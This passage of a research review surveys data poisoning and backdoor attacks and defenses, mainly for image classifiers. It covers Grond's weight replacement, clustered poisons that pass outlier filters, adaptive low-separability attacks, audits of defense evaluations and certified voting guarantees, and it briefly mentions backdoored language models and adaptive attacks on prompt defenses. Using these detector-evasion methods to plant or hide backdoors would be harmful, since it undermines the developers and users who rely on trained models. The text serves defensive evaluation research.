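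- Parameter space is the set of weights in the trained network. A backdoor has to change some of them, whatever its trigger looks like.

To look for these changes, Xu and Koffas measure how strongly each neuron reacts to the trigger. Let f(x) be the neuron's output for a clean image x, and x̃ the same image with the trigger. The score is:

> the average of ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖ over a set of clean images.

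In the backdoored networks examined, a few neurons scored far higher than the rest. A real defender couldn't calculate this score without knowing the trigger, but several defenses find such neurons indirectly, for example by looking for unusually large weights, and then remove the neurons or retrain them on clean data.

Xu and Koffas tested 12 published attacks against 17 defenses, mostly with 5% of the training data poisoned. On CIFAR-10, every attack failed against at least one defense that works on the network's weights. The most effective of these defenses, which retrains the network on a small clean dataset while shrinking outlying weights, cut every attack's success rate to 24% or less. It worked less well on a 200-class subset of ImageNet with a different network, where three of the eight attacks tested still had success rates above 75%.

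Making a trigger harder for people to see may make the backdoor easier to remove. Across four defenses that delete neurons, the visible BadNets patch averaged a 34% success rate, while WaNet's subtle image warping averaged under 3%. Xu and Koffas suspect that a network needs a stronger internal response to detect a fainter trigger, and that this response stands out in the weights.

Claims about detectors also go out of date. Nguyen and Tran reported that deleting inactive neurons could not remove the WaNet backdoor without also destroying the model's accuracy. When Xu and Koffas used a version of this defense that retrains the network after the deletions, WaNet's success rate fell from 99% to under 5%, and clean accuracy was still 93%. The retraining probably explains the difference, although the two experiments also used different poison rates.

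Xu and Koffas then built an attack, Grond, to be stealthy in all three spaces. After every epoch, the attacker finds the neurons most likely to reveal the backdoor and replaces their weights with the average for their layer, which spreads the backdoor over many neurons. Against the retraining defense, Grond succeeded 80% of the time on CIFAR-10. In a test on another network, it scored 92% with the weight replacement and 2% without it. Someone who only poisons data can't replace weights, so Grond is evidence only about attackers who supply finished models.

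Grond's poisons are sometimes easy to find in the training data. A defense that uses a special training procedure found 2,499 of 2,500 poisons when the poison rate was 5%. At 1%, it found only 208 of 500 and wrongly flagged 6,690 clean images. Whether a detector flags an item can therefore depend on how many other poisons the attacker added.

### Stealthy poisoning in regression

A regression model predicts a number, such as a house price, usually from a table of other numbers. A person can't judge a row of sensor readings at a glance, so stealth mostly means getting past software. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, let the attacker choose how much damage to give up for a lower risk of detection. The attacker picks the poisons that maximize:

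> αL − (1 − α)R,

where L is the trained model's error on clean data, R is the risk of detection, and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage.

The team defines R by taking the model trained on clean data and shifting its predictions up and down by σ, the typical size of its errors. R is the product of the poisons' errors under the two shifted models, so a single poison has the lowest risk when it lies σ from the clean prediction. At that distance, it looks like an ordinary noisy data point, but many such points on the same side can still pull the model's predictions away from the truth.

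The tests used data about loans, heart disease, house prices and energy use. Stealthier attacks did less damage to undefended models, but the defenses worked poorly against them. With α = 0.1, most defenses made the model less accurate than it was with no defense. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly keeps the data points that the model fits best. When poisoned points resemble ordinary data, TRIM can keep them and discard unusual but genuine points.

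The team's own defense, BayesClean, estimates how uncertain the model is and rejects points outside a band around its predictions. Poisons tend to increase the uncertainty and widen the band, so the defense doesn't need a preset number of points to reject. It did better than most of the other defenses when poisons made up more than about 20% to 30% of the data. BayesClean can also set aside borderline points for a person to inspect, but the team rejected those points in its experiments and so didn't test whether inspection would help.

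The attacker in these tests knows the training data and the model but not the defense, and an attack designed against a specific detector might be even more effective. The large poison rates are harder to accept. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker who finds a flaw in one sensor can often take over many identical ones with little extra effort. This is plausible for a factory that uses many identical sensors, but less so for loan records.

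### Whether anybody inspects the data

One objection to this work is that nobody reads web-scale data, so an attacker gains nothing by hiding poisoned data from people. Schwarzschild and colleagues partly share this view. But You and Lowd write that human annotation is increasingly common even for very large datasets, and that companies such as Scale AI and Appen sell it. Both views can be right, because a developer may pay people to check a fine-tuning set and never look at most of the pretraining data.

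Random inspection does not have to cover the whole dataset to meet a poison. If a share r of the items are poisons and a reviewer inspects m items at random, the chance of meeting at least one poison is:

> 1 − (1 − r)^m.

If the reviewer recognizes only a share d of the poisons they see, rd replaces r. The last column of the table assumes d is one half.

| Dataset | Items inspected | Chance of meeting a poison | Chance of recognizing one |
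|---|---|---|---|
| 1% poisoned | 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 90 poisons in 24,500 examples | 500 | 84% | 60% |
| 250 poisons in 100 million documents | 100,000 | 22% | 12% |
| 250 poisons in 100 million documents | 1,200,000 | 95% | 78% |

The second row uses the budget from *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. One person could read 500 examples in a day or two, so an attacker who poisons a fine-tuning set of this size has good reason to make the poisons look normal. In the pretraining example, reading 1.2 million documents at 30 seconds each would take 10,000 hours. A large company could afford that, but false alarms would be a bigger obstacle. If reviewers wrongly flagged even 1% of clean documents, they would have to investigate about 12,000 false alarms, and the documents they read would contain an average of three poisons in total.

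A reviewer who notices one poisoned document also has to find the others. The gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used would look strange to anyone, but the web contains plenty of broken text, so a reviewer might delete one and move on, leaving the other 249 in the dataset. The inspection would stop the attack only if the reviewer suspected that the odd string before the gibberish was a trigger and searched the rest of the data for it.

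Developers can improve these odds by using a program to select suspicious documents for review instead of sampling at random. If 1% of the selected documents are poisons, a reviewer who reads 100 of them has the 63% chance in the first row, however large the original dataset was. An attacker poisoning web-scale data therefore has more reason to worry about being flagged by the program than about being spotted by the reviewer. A small pixel change or a correct label is useful mainly if it also keeps the item out of the program's selection.

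## An audit of how backdoor defenses are tested

Xu and Koffas tested 17 defenses, including some designed by others. Readers more often learn how well a defense works from the paper that proposes it, where its designers choose the attacks, datasets and measures. In November 2025, a team published an audit of those choices across 183 papers on backdoor defenses. The team also re-ran some of the defenses under the same conditions.

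### What the 183 papers tested

The audit covers only papers published between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI. About three-quarters come from the AI conferences, and about three-quarters date from 2023 or later, so the counts mostly reflect recent practice.

For each defense, the auditors recorded whether it acts before, during or after training, whether it inspects inputs, features or weights, and what the defender must already have. Many defenses need a second trained network, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Many also need clean training data, and those that act before training often need examples of poisoned data. A developer facing an unknown attack may have neither.

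A typical paper uses three datasets, one to three kinds of network and at most five attacks, and compares the new defense with five or six older ones. CIFAR-10 is the most common dataset and ResNet the most common kind of network. The most common attacks, both from 2017, are BadNets and Blended, which lays a faint second image over the whole picture. The usual poison rates are 1% and 5%.

| What the papers did | All papers | AI conferences | Security conferences |
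|---|---|---|---|
| Considered an adaptive attacker | 58% | 55% | 67% |
| Reported ASR | not given | 65% | 80% |
| Reported clean accuracy | not given | 48% | 39% |
| Reported running time | about 5% | not given | not given |
| Reported how stealthy the attacks were | 5% (9 papers) | not given | not given |

Omitting clean accuracy matters because a defense can stop an attack by ruining the model. A network that labels every image "cat" will never label a triggered image "dog", so its attack success rate (ASR) is zero. The omission is harmless for defenses that only detect backdoored models, since they don't change the model's accuracy. But if 80% of the security papers report ASR and 39% report clean accuracy, at least 41% of them report ASR without clean accuracy.

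The auditors write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defenses against adaptive attackers, who know the defense and design their attack to beat it. But by their own count, 58% of the papers they audited, or about 106, include such a test. That count covers weak adaptive attacks as well as strong ones, so the share of papers with a demanding test, which the audit doesn't measure, could be much lower.

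The introduction and conclusion also disagree about a figure for datasets. The introduction states that 73% of the defenses were evaluated on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, while the conclusion states that 73% were evaluated only on those two. The introduction is probably right, because most of the papers used three datasets.

### Re-running 16 defenses

The auditors ran their own experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, the full 1,000-class ImageNet. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer design that few of the 183 papers tested. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor (a noise pattern that works on any image) and Narcissus, the only clean-label attack of the five. The auditors ran most of the attacks at poison rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and also applied the defenses to clean data.

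The auditors give the number of defenses as 16 in the abstract and 15 in the discussion. Their list has 16 entries, three of which detect backdoored models and so need separate scoring. The auditors completed 2,798 runs, excluding two of the detectors and every run that timed out, and these took more than 170 days of computing. Wu et al. report 8,000 evaluations in *BackdoorBench*, but of only nine defenses.

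The table shows average results for six of the defenses at a poison rate of 1%.

| Defense | Method | CIFAR-100 ASR | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K ASR | ImageNet-1K clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Picks out a clean subset of the data | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |
| NAD | Retrains the model to imitate a copy tuned on clean data | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| PDB | Plants a harmless backdoor of the defender's own | 36.7% | 64.8% | did not finish | did not finish |
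| Trap and Replace | Confines the backdoor to a replaceable part of the network | 18.1% | 55.2% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| I-BAU | Finds likely triggers and trains the model to ignore them | 24.6% | 40.2% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| BadExpert | Filters suspicious inputs | 73.9% | 82.1% | 57.3% | 76.8% |

Undefended networks trained on clean data averaged 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K. The defended averages cover only the runs that finished, so small differences between rows mean little.

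On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift kept clean accuracy high and attack success rate (ASR) low, and it did so on all four networks. The other defenses that finished either left the backdoor working or sharply reduced clean accuracy. PDB did best on MNIST, with about 99% clean accuracy and an ASR below 10%, but could not finish ImageNet-1K within the time limit.

Metasift's CIFAR-100 results make its success less impressive. It left the networks with about 12% accuracy even without poisoning, and at a 20% poison rate the ASR was still 68%. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), which introduced the method, states that it can confidently identify about 5% of a dataset as clean. This subset was meant as a starting point for other defenses. On CIFAR-100, 5% is 25 images per class, too few to train an accurate network from scratch.

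But 5% of ImageNet-1K is only about 64 images per class, which would not normally be enough either. The networks may have already learned from other data, since the undefended ViT-B/16 reached 91% on CIFAR-100, which is hard to achieve from random weights. If the ImageNet-1K networks started from weights trained on clean ImageNet photographs, Metasift only had to pick images that wouldn't damage those weights. Training the same networks on a random 5% of the poisoned data would show how much the sifting contributed.

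The attacks also varied in strength against undefended networks. AdvDoor and Narcissus succeeded less than 2% of the time on ImageNet-1K and less than 6% on MNIST. Narcissus poisons only one class, which makes up just 0.1% of ImageNet-1K. The ImageNet-1K results therefore come from three dirty-label attacks and provide no evidence about clean-label ones.

The defenses reduced accuracy when run on clean data, a drawback that most of the 183 papers don't discuss. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 80% without a defense to 68% with NAD and 40% with I-BAU. Developers who use such a defense as a precaution lose accuracy even if nobody attacks them.

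The auditors also repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times for each defense. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half. A defense paper that reports only one run could easily be reporting an unusually good result.

### A score for variation across datasets

To measure whether a defense works equally well on different datasets, the auditors introduce the mean absolute difference score (MADS):

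> MADS = (1 / EK) Σₑ Σₖ |ASRₑₖ − μₑ|.

E is the number of experiments, each run with the same settings on K datasets. ASRₑₖ is the attack success rate (ASR) in experiment e on dataset k, and μₑ is the average ASR of experiment e over the K datasets. A low score means the ASR hardly changes between datasets.

It doesn't mean that the defense works. Consider one experiment on three datasets with three invented defenses:

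| Defense | MNIST ASR | CIFAR-100 ASR | ImageNet-1K ASR | MADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps everywhere, but unevenly | 2% | 10% | 30% | 10.7 |
| Never stops the attack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Makes the model label everything "cat" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The first defense has an average ASR of 14%. Its distances from that average are 12, 4 and 16 points, which have a mean of 10.7. That is the worst score of the three, even though this defense is the only one worth using.

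The re-run produced a result close to the third row. The auditors point out that Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the scores nearest zero, but that the first two had lost most or all of their accuracy on ImageNet-1K and PDB had not finished on that dataset.

The score also varies for reasons unrelated to the defense. Against an undefended ResNet-18, the Blended attack succeeded 100% of the time on MNIST, 51% on CIFAR-100 and 85% on ImageNet-1K. A defense that did nothing would get a MADS of about 18 on those figures. Dividing each ASR by the undefended ASR would remove most of this effect, but papers would still have to report clean accuracy alongside the score.

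### Default settings and the choice of defenses

The auditors ran each defense with the default settings in its official code. They concede that this probably understates how well several defenses work, but they consider it the only fair option, since many papers give no method for choosing settings in an unfamiliar situation and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune against it.

That argument is good for the ASR but weaker for clean accuracy. A defender can't see whether a hidden backdoor still works, but can measure accuracy on ordinary images, and would change the settings or drop the defense if that accuracy fell from 69% to 2%. The collapses on ImageNet-1K show that the default settings don't carry over to large datasets, but not whether the methods themselves can. Tuning each defense for clean accuracy alone would help to settle that.

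The re-run adds to the problem by omitting CIFAR-10, the dataset researchers most often use to test these defenses. Unlike the Maryland re-tests, it does not reproduce the published results, so a low score could reflect a weak defense, unsuitable defaults or a mistake in running someone else's code. At least one result seems to come from such a mistake. Poisoning should not improve accuracy, but the auditors' ResNet-18 reached 58% on ImageNet-1K when trained on clean data and 64% or 65% when trained on poisoned data.

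The sixteen defenses tested are also fewer than a tenth of those in the audit. The auditors selected them for working public code, variety, recency and ease of use, and acknowledge that the selection could count as cherry-picking. One success on ImageNet-1K therefore doesn't show that a similar share of all published defenses would fail there. Requiring working code may even have favored better-documented defenses. The results are much stronger evidence that success on one dataset is a poor predictor of success on another, because the same defenses' rankings changed so drastically between datasets.

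In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues raise the same concern about detectors. Detectors identify backdoored language models very accurately on standard benchmarks, but Yan and colleagues question whether they stay accurate when an attacker plants the backdoor in a different way.

### Faults shared with other security research

Some of these faults may have little to do with poisoning. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for ten common errors in 30 papers on subjects such as malware detection and network intrusion. The papers came from the same four security conferences as those in the 2025 audit. Two reviewers read each paper independently, and their ratings agreed well (0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement).

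Every paper had at least three of the errors. In 90%, the data at least partly misrepresented the real problem, and in 73% the model learned from information it would not have in practice. More than half used an unsuitable threat model or performance measure, or tested only in the laboratory without discussing the practical limits. Arp and colleagues asked the papers' authors for their views. The 49 who replied agreed with 63% of the findings on average, so some of these judgments are open to dispute.

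The reliance on CIFAR-10, the missing accuracy figures and the missing running times all have counterparts in that list. So does the neglect of adaptive attackers, but the shares aren't comparable, because Arp and colleagues mostly studied systems whose designers may not have thought about attacks on machine learning at all. Backdoor-defense papers are entirely about an attack, so the neglect of adaptive attackers in 42% of them is harder to excuse.

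Failure to test on clean models seems more specific to poisoning research. A test of a backdoor defense can start from a poisoned model and never include a clean one, whereas a test of a malware detector has to include harmless programs. The most similar problem in the older study is the base-rate fallacy, in which researchers forget how rare attacks are. Arp and colleagues found it fully present in 10% of papers and partly present in others. Leaving out clean models would be a serious problem in tests of detectors for backdoored models, because these detectors, like human reviewers of training data, could raise mostly false alarms if backdoors were rare.

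Easy datasets make methods look accurate in most machine-learning research, but in poisoning research they can also make an attack fail before the defense acts, as happened with AdvDoor and Narcissus on MNIST. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. Of 50 papers on defenses against poisoning in this setting, about 30% used only MNIST, which Khan and colleagues describe as intrinsically robust, and 40% used simplistic attacks. Their own tests involve attackers who alter the updates directly, which gives them more power than poisoning data would.

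Research on language models has introduced further faults that are not specific to poisoning. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that 74% did not identify the exact model version used. In 47%, the researchers at least partly generalized their findings to models they had not tested, which resembles judging a defense on ResNets alone. In 20 papers, the researchers used, or probably used, internet training data without checking it for poisoning, and none of the 20 discussed the risk.

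These comparisons can't isolate what is specific to poisoning, because the audits define errors differently and cover different years. The 30 papers in the oldest audit predate most of the backdoor defenses.

### The auditors' recommendations

The audit recommends choosing datasets, networks and attacks for variety rather than number. Five visible patch triggers all test much the same thing, so a paper should include triggers that are stealthy in the image, in the features and in the weights. The audit also recommends an adaptive attack in every paper, repeated runs with a measure of spread, and equal tuning effort for the new defense and the defenses it is compared with.

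Because the re-run took so much computing, the audit proposes a public list of baseline results that later papers could cite instead of repeating the experiments. Researchers could tune their defenses to the list, as with any fixed benchmark, so somebody would have to keep adding new attacks. The list also couldn't supply adaptive attacks, which have to target the new defense.

Other recommendations take very little work. A paper should report the undefended ASR, which many now omit, and the running time with and without the defense on the same hardware. It should also report clean accuracy after applying the defense to an unpoisoned model. Researchers who have trained a clean model as a control can get that figure by running the defense once more.

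## Adaptive attacks on poisoning defenses

More than half of the audited papers considered an attacker who knows the defense, but the value of such a test depends on how hard the evaluators try to break the defense. A defense that stops every published attack can still fail against a new one designed with knowledge of how it works.

In a sound adaptive test, the experimenters act as an attacker who knows the defense and targets the assumption it depends on. They also tune the attack as hard as the designers tuned the defense. For example, a defense that deletes training images that look unusual for their class assumes that harmful images look unusual. To test it, the experimenters have to search seriously for harmful images that look ordinary. Running ten published attacks is not an adaptive test if all ten produce unusual images, and neither is running one of them with more poisoned images.

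### Where the norm came from

The norm comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters to fool a trained model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on making the model's gradients useless to an attacker. Attacks designed to get around this obstacle broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini and colleagues, 2019) then gave guidance on testing defenses.

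Guidance alone did not solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke 13 more defenses, even though the designers had tried to test them adaptively. In 2025, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, wrote that many evaluations still lack rigor.

Testing against a fixed set of attacks can also make language model defenses look more robust than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against harmful or manipulative prompts. The original evaluations of most of these defenses reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. These attacks target models that have already been trained, so the results are not direct evidence about poisoning.

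### Poisons placed close together

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) made the case for adaptive tests of poisoning defenses in the same year as the paper on obfuscated gradients. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, they attacked five filters that remove outliers before training. The attacker wanted to raise a classifier's overall error and could add poisons equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender removed the most unusual 5% of each class and trained a linear classifier on the rest.

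| Filter | Points it removes | Contribution against one of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Far from the center of their class | Essential, because it limits how extreme a poison can be |
| Slab | Far from the class center along the line joining the two centers | Cut the error by a few percentage points |
| Loss | Poorly fitted by a model trained on all the data | Cut the error by a few points on spam |
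| SVD | Outside the main patterns of variation in the data | None |
| Nearest neighbor | Far from their fifth-nearest neighbor | None |

The nearest-neighbor filter shows the weakness most clearly. It flags a point if few others are nearby, which works for random errors because they rarely fall in the same place. But an attacker can put poisons next to each other. The spam dataset has 4,137 training emails, so a 3% budget allows about 124 poisons. If the attacker places them in two tight groups of similar size, each poison has dozens of close neighbors and passes the filter, however far the groups are from the genuine emails.

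Grouping the poisons might be expected to weaken them, but Koh and colleagues prove that for some common linear models it doesn't have to. Consider a support vector machine, where a training point x with label y and weights f has the loss max(0, 1 − y f·x). While this loss is above zero, the point pulls on the weights with a force proportional to yx. For m poisons x₁, …, xₘ with the same label, the total pull is:

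> y(x₁ + … + xₘ) = m · yx̄,

where x̄ is their average. So m copies of x̄ have the same effect as m different poisons. The copies also pass the filter if its accepted region is convex, meaning that the average of any accepted points is also accepted. Two distinct points, one for each class, can therefore replace any larger set. The proof assumes that the accepted region stays fixed, although in practice adding poisons shifts it somewhat.

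The L2 and slab filters are harder to fool in this way, because 3% of the data can barely move the center of a class. For these, the attacker searches only among points that the filters would accept:

> choose P to maximize the test error of θ(P), where every poison in P passes the filter.

The best attack raised the error on spam from 3% to 24% and on movie reviews from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five filters the defender used. On spam, an improved version of an older attack reached only 10% against the loss filter. A designer who tested with that attack would have reported less than half the error that a stronger attacker could cause.

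The results varied widely between datasets. One attack raised the error of a classifier that told dogs from fish from 1% to 8%, but hardly affected one that told handwritten ones from sevens. An earlier analysis had proved that no attack with so few poisoned examples could do much damage to the digit classifier if the defender combined the L2 and slab filters.

All of these models were linear classifiers, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. A person might also have noticed the poisons, since a list of word counts that passes a filter may not correspond to a readable email. The study is strong evidence that these five filters shouldn't be trusted just because they catch ordinary outliers, but it is much weaker evidence about what an outsider could do to a deep network.

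### Poisons that do not form a cluster

Defenses for deep networks often look for outliers in the network's internal features. A backdoored network usually responds so strongly to the trigger that the poisons form their own cluster, separate from the clean images with the same label. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, asked whether a backdoor has to produce this separation. Earlier attackers had avoided the separation by controlling how the victim trained, but in this paper the attacker could only alter data, and the victim trained a network from scratch.

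The attack leaves the correct labels on some images that contain the trigger, so the network has to use the rest of the picture as well as the trigger to decide the class. It also uses weaker and more varied triggers in the training data than the one the attacker uses later, which scatters the poisons and helps the later trigger activate the backdoor.

Qi and colleagues applied these ideas to the BadNets patch and Blended's faint overlay. They tested the original and adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet, against four defenses that search for clusters. Each defense removed the images it flagged, and they trained a new network on the rest. The table gives the new network's ASR, averaged over three runs.

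| Attack | No defense | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Blended | 89.0% | 58.6% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 5.7% |
| Adaptive version of Blended | 76.5% | 62.0% | 76.0% | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive version of BadNets | 97.5% | 93.1% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE stopped all six older attacks in the study. It removed 96% of the mislabeled Blended poisons, but only 7% of those from the adaptive version of Blended and none from the adaptive version of BadNets.

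The other three defenses look weaker even without an adaptive attack. Blended kept nearly all of its success against Activation Clustering and SCAn, and most of it against Spectral Signatures. A careful choice of published attacks would have exposed these weaknesses. Patch-trigger attacks, though, succeeded against all four defenses because they were adapted.

Qi and colleagues also checked that both parts of the design were necessary. Without the correctly labeled images, SPECTRE removed 67% of the adaptive Blended poisons and cut the ASR to 9%. Without the weaker, varied triggers, the ASR was only 52% even with no defense. Using fewer poisons wasn't enough to evade SPECTRE, which still removed 84% of the ordinary Blended poisons when there were only 50.

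The adaptive attacks in the table had larger poisoning budgets than the others. Every attack used 150 mislabeled images, but the adaptive versions added another 150 or 300 triggered images with correct labels. The total is still below 1% of CIFAR-10.

The adaptive attacks also became much easier to detect once there were about 1,000 mislabeled poisons, because the network learned a strong response to the trigger anyway. Defense papers often use a 5% poison rate, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. A defense designer who runs these attacks only at that rate is probably testing them where they are weakest.

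Even at the smaller budget, the poisons and clean images still had different distributions, though much closer together than in ordinary attacks. The team found this by drawing the best possible boundary between them, using knowledge of which images were poisons. A defender doesn't have that knowledge and can't draw the boundary directly, but a better detector could find the remaining difference.

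### How defenders replied

*TED-LaST* (2025) is one such reply. It strengthens TED, a detector that follows an input through the layers of a network instead of looking for clusters in one layer. *TED-LaST* reports that the strengthened detector catches both adaptive attacks in the table above and withstands a stronger one devised for the paper.

This is better than testing only against the attacks that prompted the reply. But the same people built both the detector and the attack, so they had more reason to stop looking for a stronger attack once theirs failed. A separate team with the same information and a reason to break the detector would provide a harder test.

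Defenders can also examine the network's weights, which can still reveal a backdoor when the poisons are hidden among clean images in feature space. Grond, the attack by Xu and Koffas, can evade these defenses too if the attacker controls the training. Each new defense makes its own assumption, so a test aimed at the old assumption doesn't cover it.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that data filters which stopped known attacks on language models failed to stop a new one.

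### Why adaptive tests cost more for poisoning

Someone attacking a trained image classifier can change an image, see how the output changes and try again thousands of times on the same model. A poisoner's changes take effect only through training, so testing a new version of the attack may require training another network.

The defense can double the number of networks to train, because SPECTRE and similar methods need one network to find suspicious images and another trained on the images that remain. A team that tries 20 versions of an attack and runs each one three times must train 20 × 3 × 2 = 120 networks for one defense on one dataset, and more if it also varies the poison budget. This gives researchers a strong incentive to stop after one or two versions, even though that is a weak search.

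Simple models allow faster attacks. Koh and colleagues chose a set of bad weights, then searched for poisons that would make training produce them, without working backwards through training at every step. This attack reached 17% error on the spam data in 27 seconds, while one that followed gradients took 286 minutes. They also found that the attacker could calculate the L2 and slab filters once, from clean data alone, and still do almost as much damage. The faster attack depends on mathematical properties that deep networks lack.

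Adaptive attacks are hardest to test on language models. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers have no good way to optimize text poisons. Researchers can test a filter on a small model, but an attack that fails there might still work on a larger one. Checking whether poisons get past the filter requires no training, but researchers still have to train a model to learn whether the remaining poisons do harm.

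### How much the attacker should know

A real poisoner may not know the defense, because the attacker often has to release the poisons before the developer has chosen one, and the developer may never publish the choice. Testing a defense against an attacker who knows every detail of it could therefore lead researchers to reject a defense that would have worked in practice.

Security researchers reply that defenders shouldn't depend on secrecy, because employees leave, companies publish papers, and many developers use the same public tools. The attacker may not need the details anyway. Koh and colleagues built each attack to get past all five filters, so the attacker didn't need to know which one the defender had picked.

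They also tested what happens when the attacker is wrong about how the defender trains the model. When the defender's penalty on large weights was a tenth of what the attacker expected, the strongest attack still produced 22% error against the L2 filter, but the error from another attack fell below 10%. When the defender changed the optimizer or the loss function, all the attacks remained effective against every filter except the loss filter, which greatly reduced the damage. The loss filter removes points based on the trained model, so an attacker who is wrong about the model is also wrong about which points the filter will accept. Secrecy may therefore help some defenses more than others.

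Carnerero-Cano and colleagues make the opposing case most fully in their 2026 study of regression, in which the attacker doesn't know the defense. They argue that separate adaptive attacks wouldn't give a fair comparison because defenses differ too much in their requirements. For example, one defense in their study needs a small set of trusted clean data, while another doesn't. A single attack tests every defense on the same problem and resembles what an attacker who can't see the defense would do.

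The BayesClean team concedes that an attack designed without knowledge of the defense may be weaker than one designed for a known defense. When a defense fails against an attacker who doesn't know it, an informed attacker with the same budget could do at least as well by running the same attack. Most of the older defenses in the study failed this way, so an adaptive test was hardly necessary to reject them. When a defense does well, as the team's own BayesClean did at high poison rates, the test doesn't show how it would perform against an informed attacker. BayesClean relies on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, so that estimate is the obvious thing to attack.

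Limited-knowledge tests are good for comparing defenses and estimating ordinary risk. Claiming that a defense is secure also requires an adaptive test, because attackers can read the paper once it is published.

### What a failed attack proves

An adaptive attack can have a low attack success rate (ASR) because the defense is good, because the attacker was unskilled, or because the attacker ran out of computing time, and the ASR alone does not show which.

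The work on outlier filters shows how large this problem can be. At a 30% budget, far above the usual 3%, one of the attacks by Koh and colleagues raised the error on handwritten digits by 7.5 percentage points, while an attack the same three researchers had published in 2017 raised it by 39 points. They suggest that the newer attack may have been poorly tuned or may not suit large budgets. If they had tested a defense of their own with only the newer attack, they would have greatly overrated the defense.

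An attack's failure is more informative if experimenters show that the attack succeeds when the defense is switched off. They should also measure whether the attack achieved its intermediate aim, as Qi and colleagues did by measuring how separate the poisons were from the clean images. If an attack meant to merge the two groups leaves them far apart, its failure is weak evidence that the defense works. If the attack merges them and the defense still finds the poisons, the defense must be using some other information, and its designers should be able to explain what that is.

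Raising the poisoning budget also helps show whether an attack failed because it was broken. If an attack fails with 150 poisons but succeeds with 400, the results give a rough limit on the defense's protection. An attack that fails at every budget, even with half of the dataset poisoned, is probably broken. Even when the attacks are well run, their failure shows only that the defense withstood those attacks at the budgets tested.

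### Guarantees in place of attack tests

A certified guarantee is a proof about every attack within a stated budget, so it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. One way to obtain it is to split the training data, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' predictions by vote.

Suppose a developer divides CIFAR-10 into 50 parts of 1,000 images and trains one network on each. The rule that assigns an image to a part must depend only on that image, so that adding a poisoned image doesn't move other images to different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same network. When the networks classify an image of a parrot, 31 vote "bird", 12 vote "dog" and the other seven are split among other classes.

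Each added poison lands in one part and can change one vote. The worst change takes a vote from "bird" and gives it to "dog", which narrows the lead by two. If N₁ is the number of votes for the winner and N₂ the number for the runner-up, k poisons cannot change the result as long as:

> 2k < N₁ − N₂.

"Bird" leads "dog" by 31 votes to 12, so adding nine poisoned images cannot change the answer. In the worst case, they would leave 22 votes for "bird" and 21 for "dog". A tenth could reverse the result. Replacing an image instead of adding one may affect two parts, the one that loses the old image and the one that gains the new one, so the guarantee then covers only four replacements.

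The guarantee holds however the attacker made the poisons, whether or not their labels are correct, and even if the attacker knows the defense. It also applies to images that contain a trigger. But it only ensures that the poisons don't change the vote. If the clean networks would have classified the parrot as a frog, the guarantee applies to that wrong answer.

Using more parts lets the defense tolerate more changed votes but leaves each network with less training data. The table shows the best case, in which every network gives the same answer.

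| Parts | CIFAR-10 images per part | Added poisons a unanimous vote can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,500 | 9 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 24 |
| 250 | 200 | 124 |
| 1,001 | about 50 | 500 |

Attack experiments on this dataset usually allow 500 poisons, or 1% of the training set. Guaranteeing an answer against that many would leave each network with about five images per class, and nearly all of the networks would still have to agree. Even 2,500 images are too few to train an accurate network from scratch, since a ResNet-18 trained on that many in the Maryland tests reached only 60% accuracy. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy, and starting from a network trained on trusted data would also help. The developer must also run every network each time the system classifies an image. The method is harder to apply to free text, because two models rarely write the same answer and there is no simple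 way to count votes.

Other guarantees apply to a single model. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* writes the attacker's changes to the data, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem. Solving it gives the worst possible attack, and therefore an exact limit on the damage. Earlier methods never certify an unsafe model, but the limit they calculate may be far above the damage any attack could do, so they can fail to certify a safe one.

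Exactness has so far limited the method to small linear models. The method also assumes fixed starting weights and a fixed order of training examples, so the guarantee covers one training run and may not hold if the developer retrains with a different random seed.

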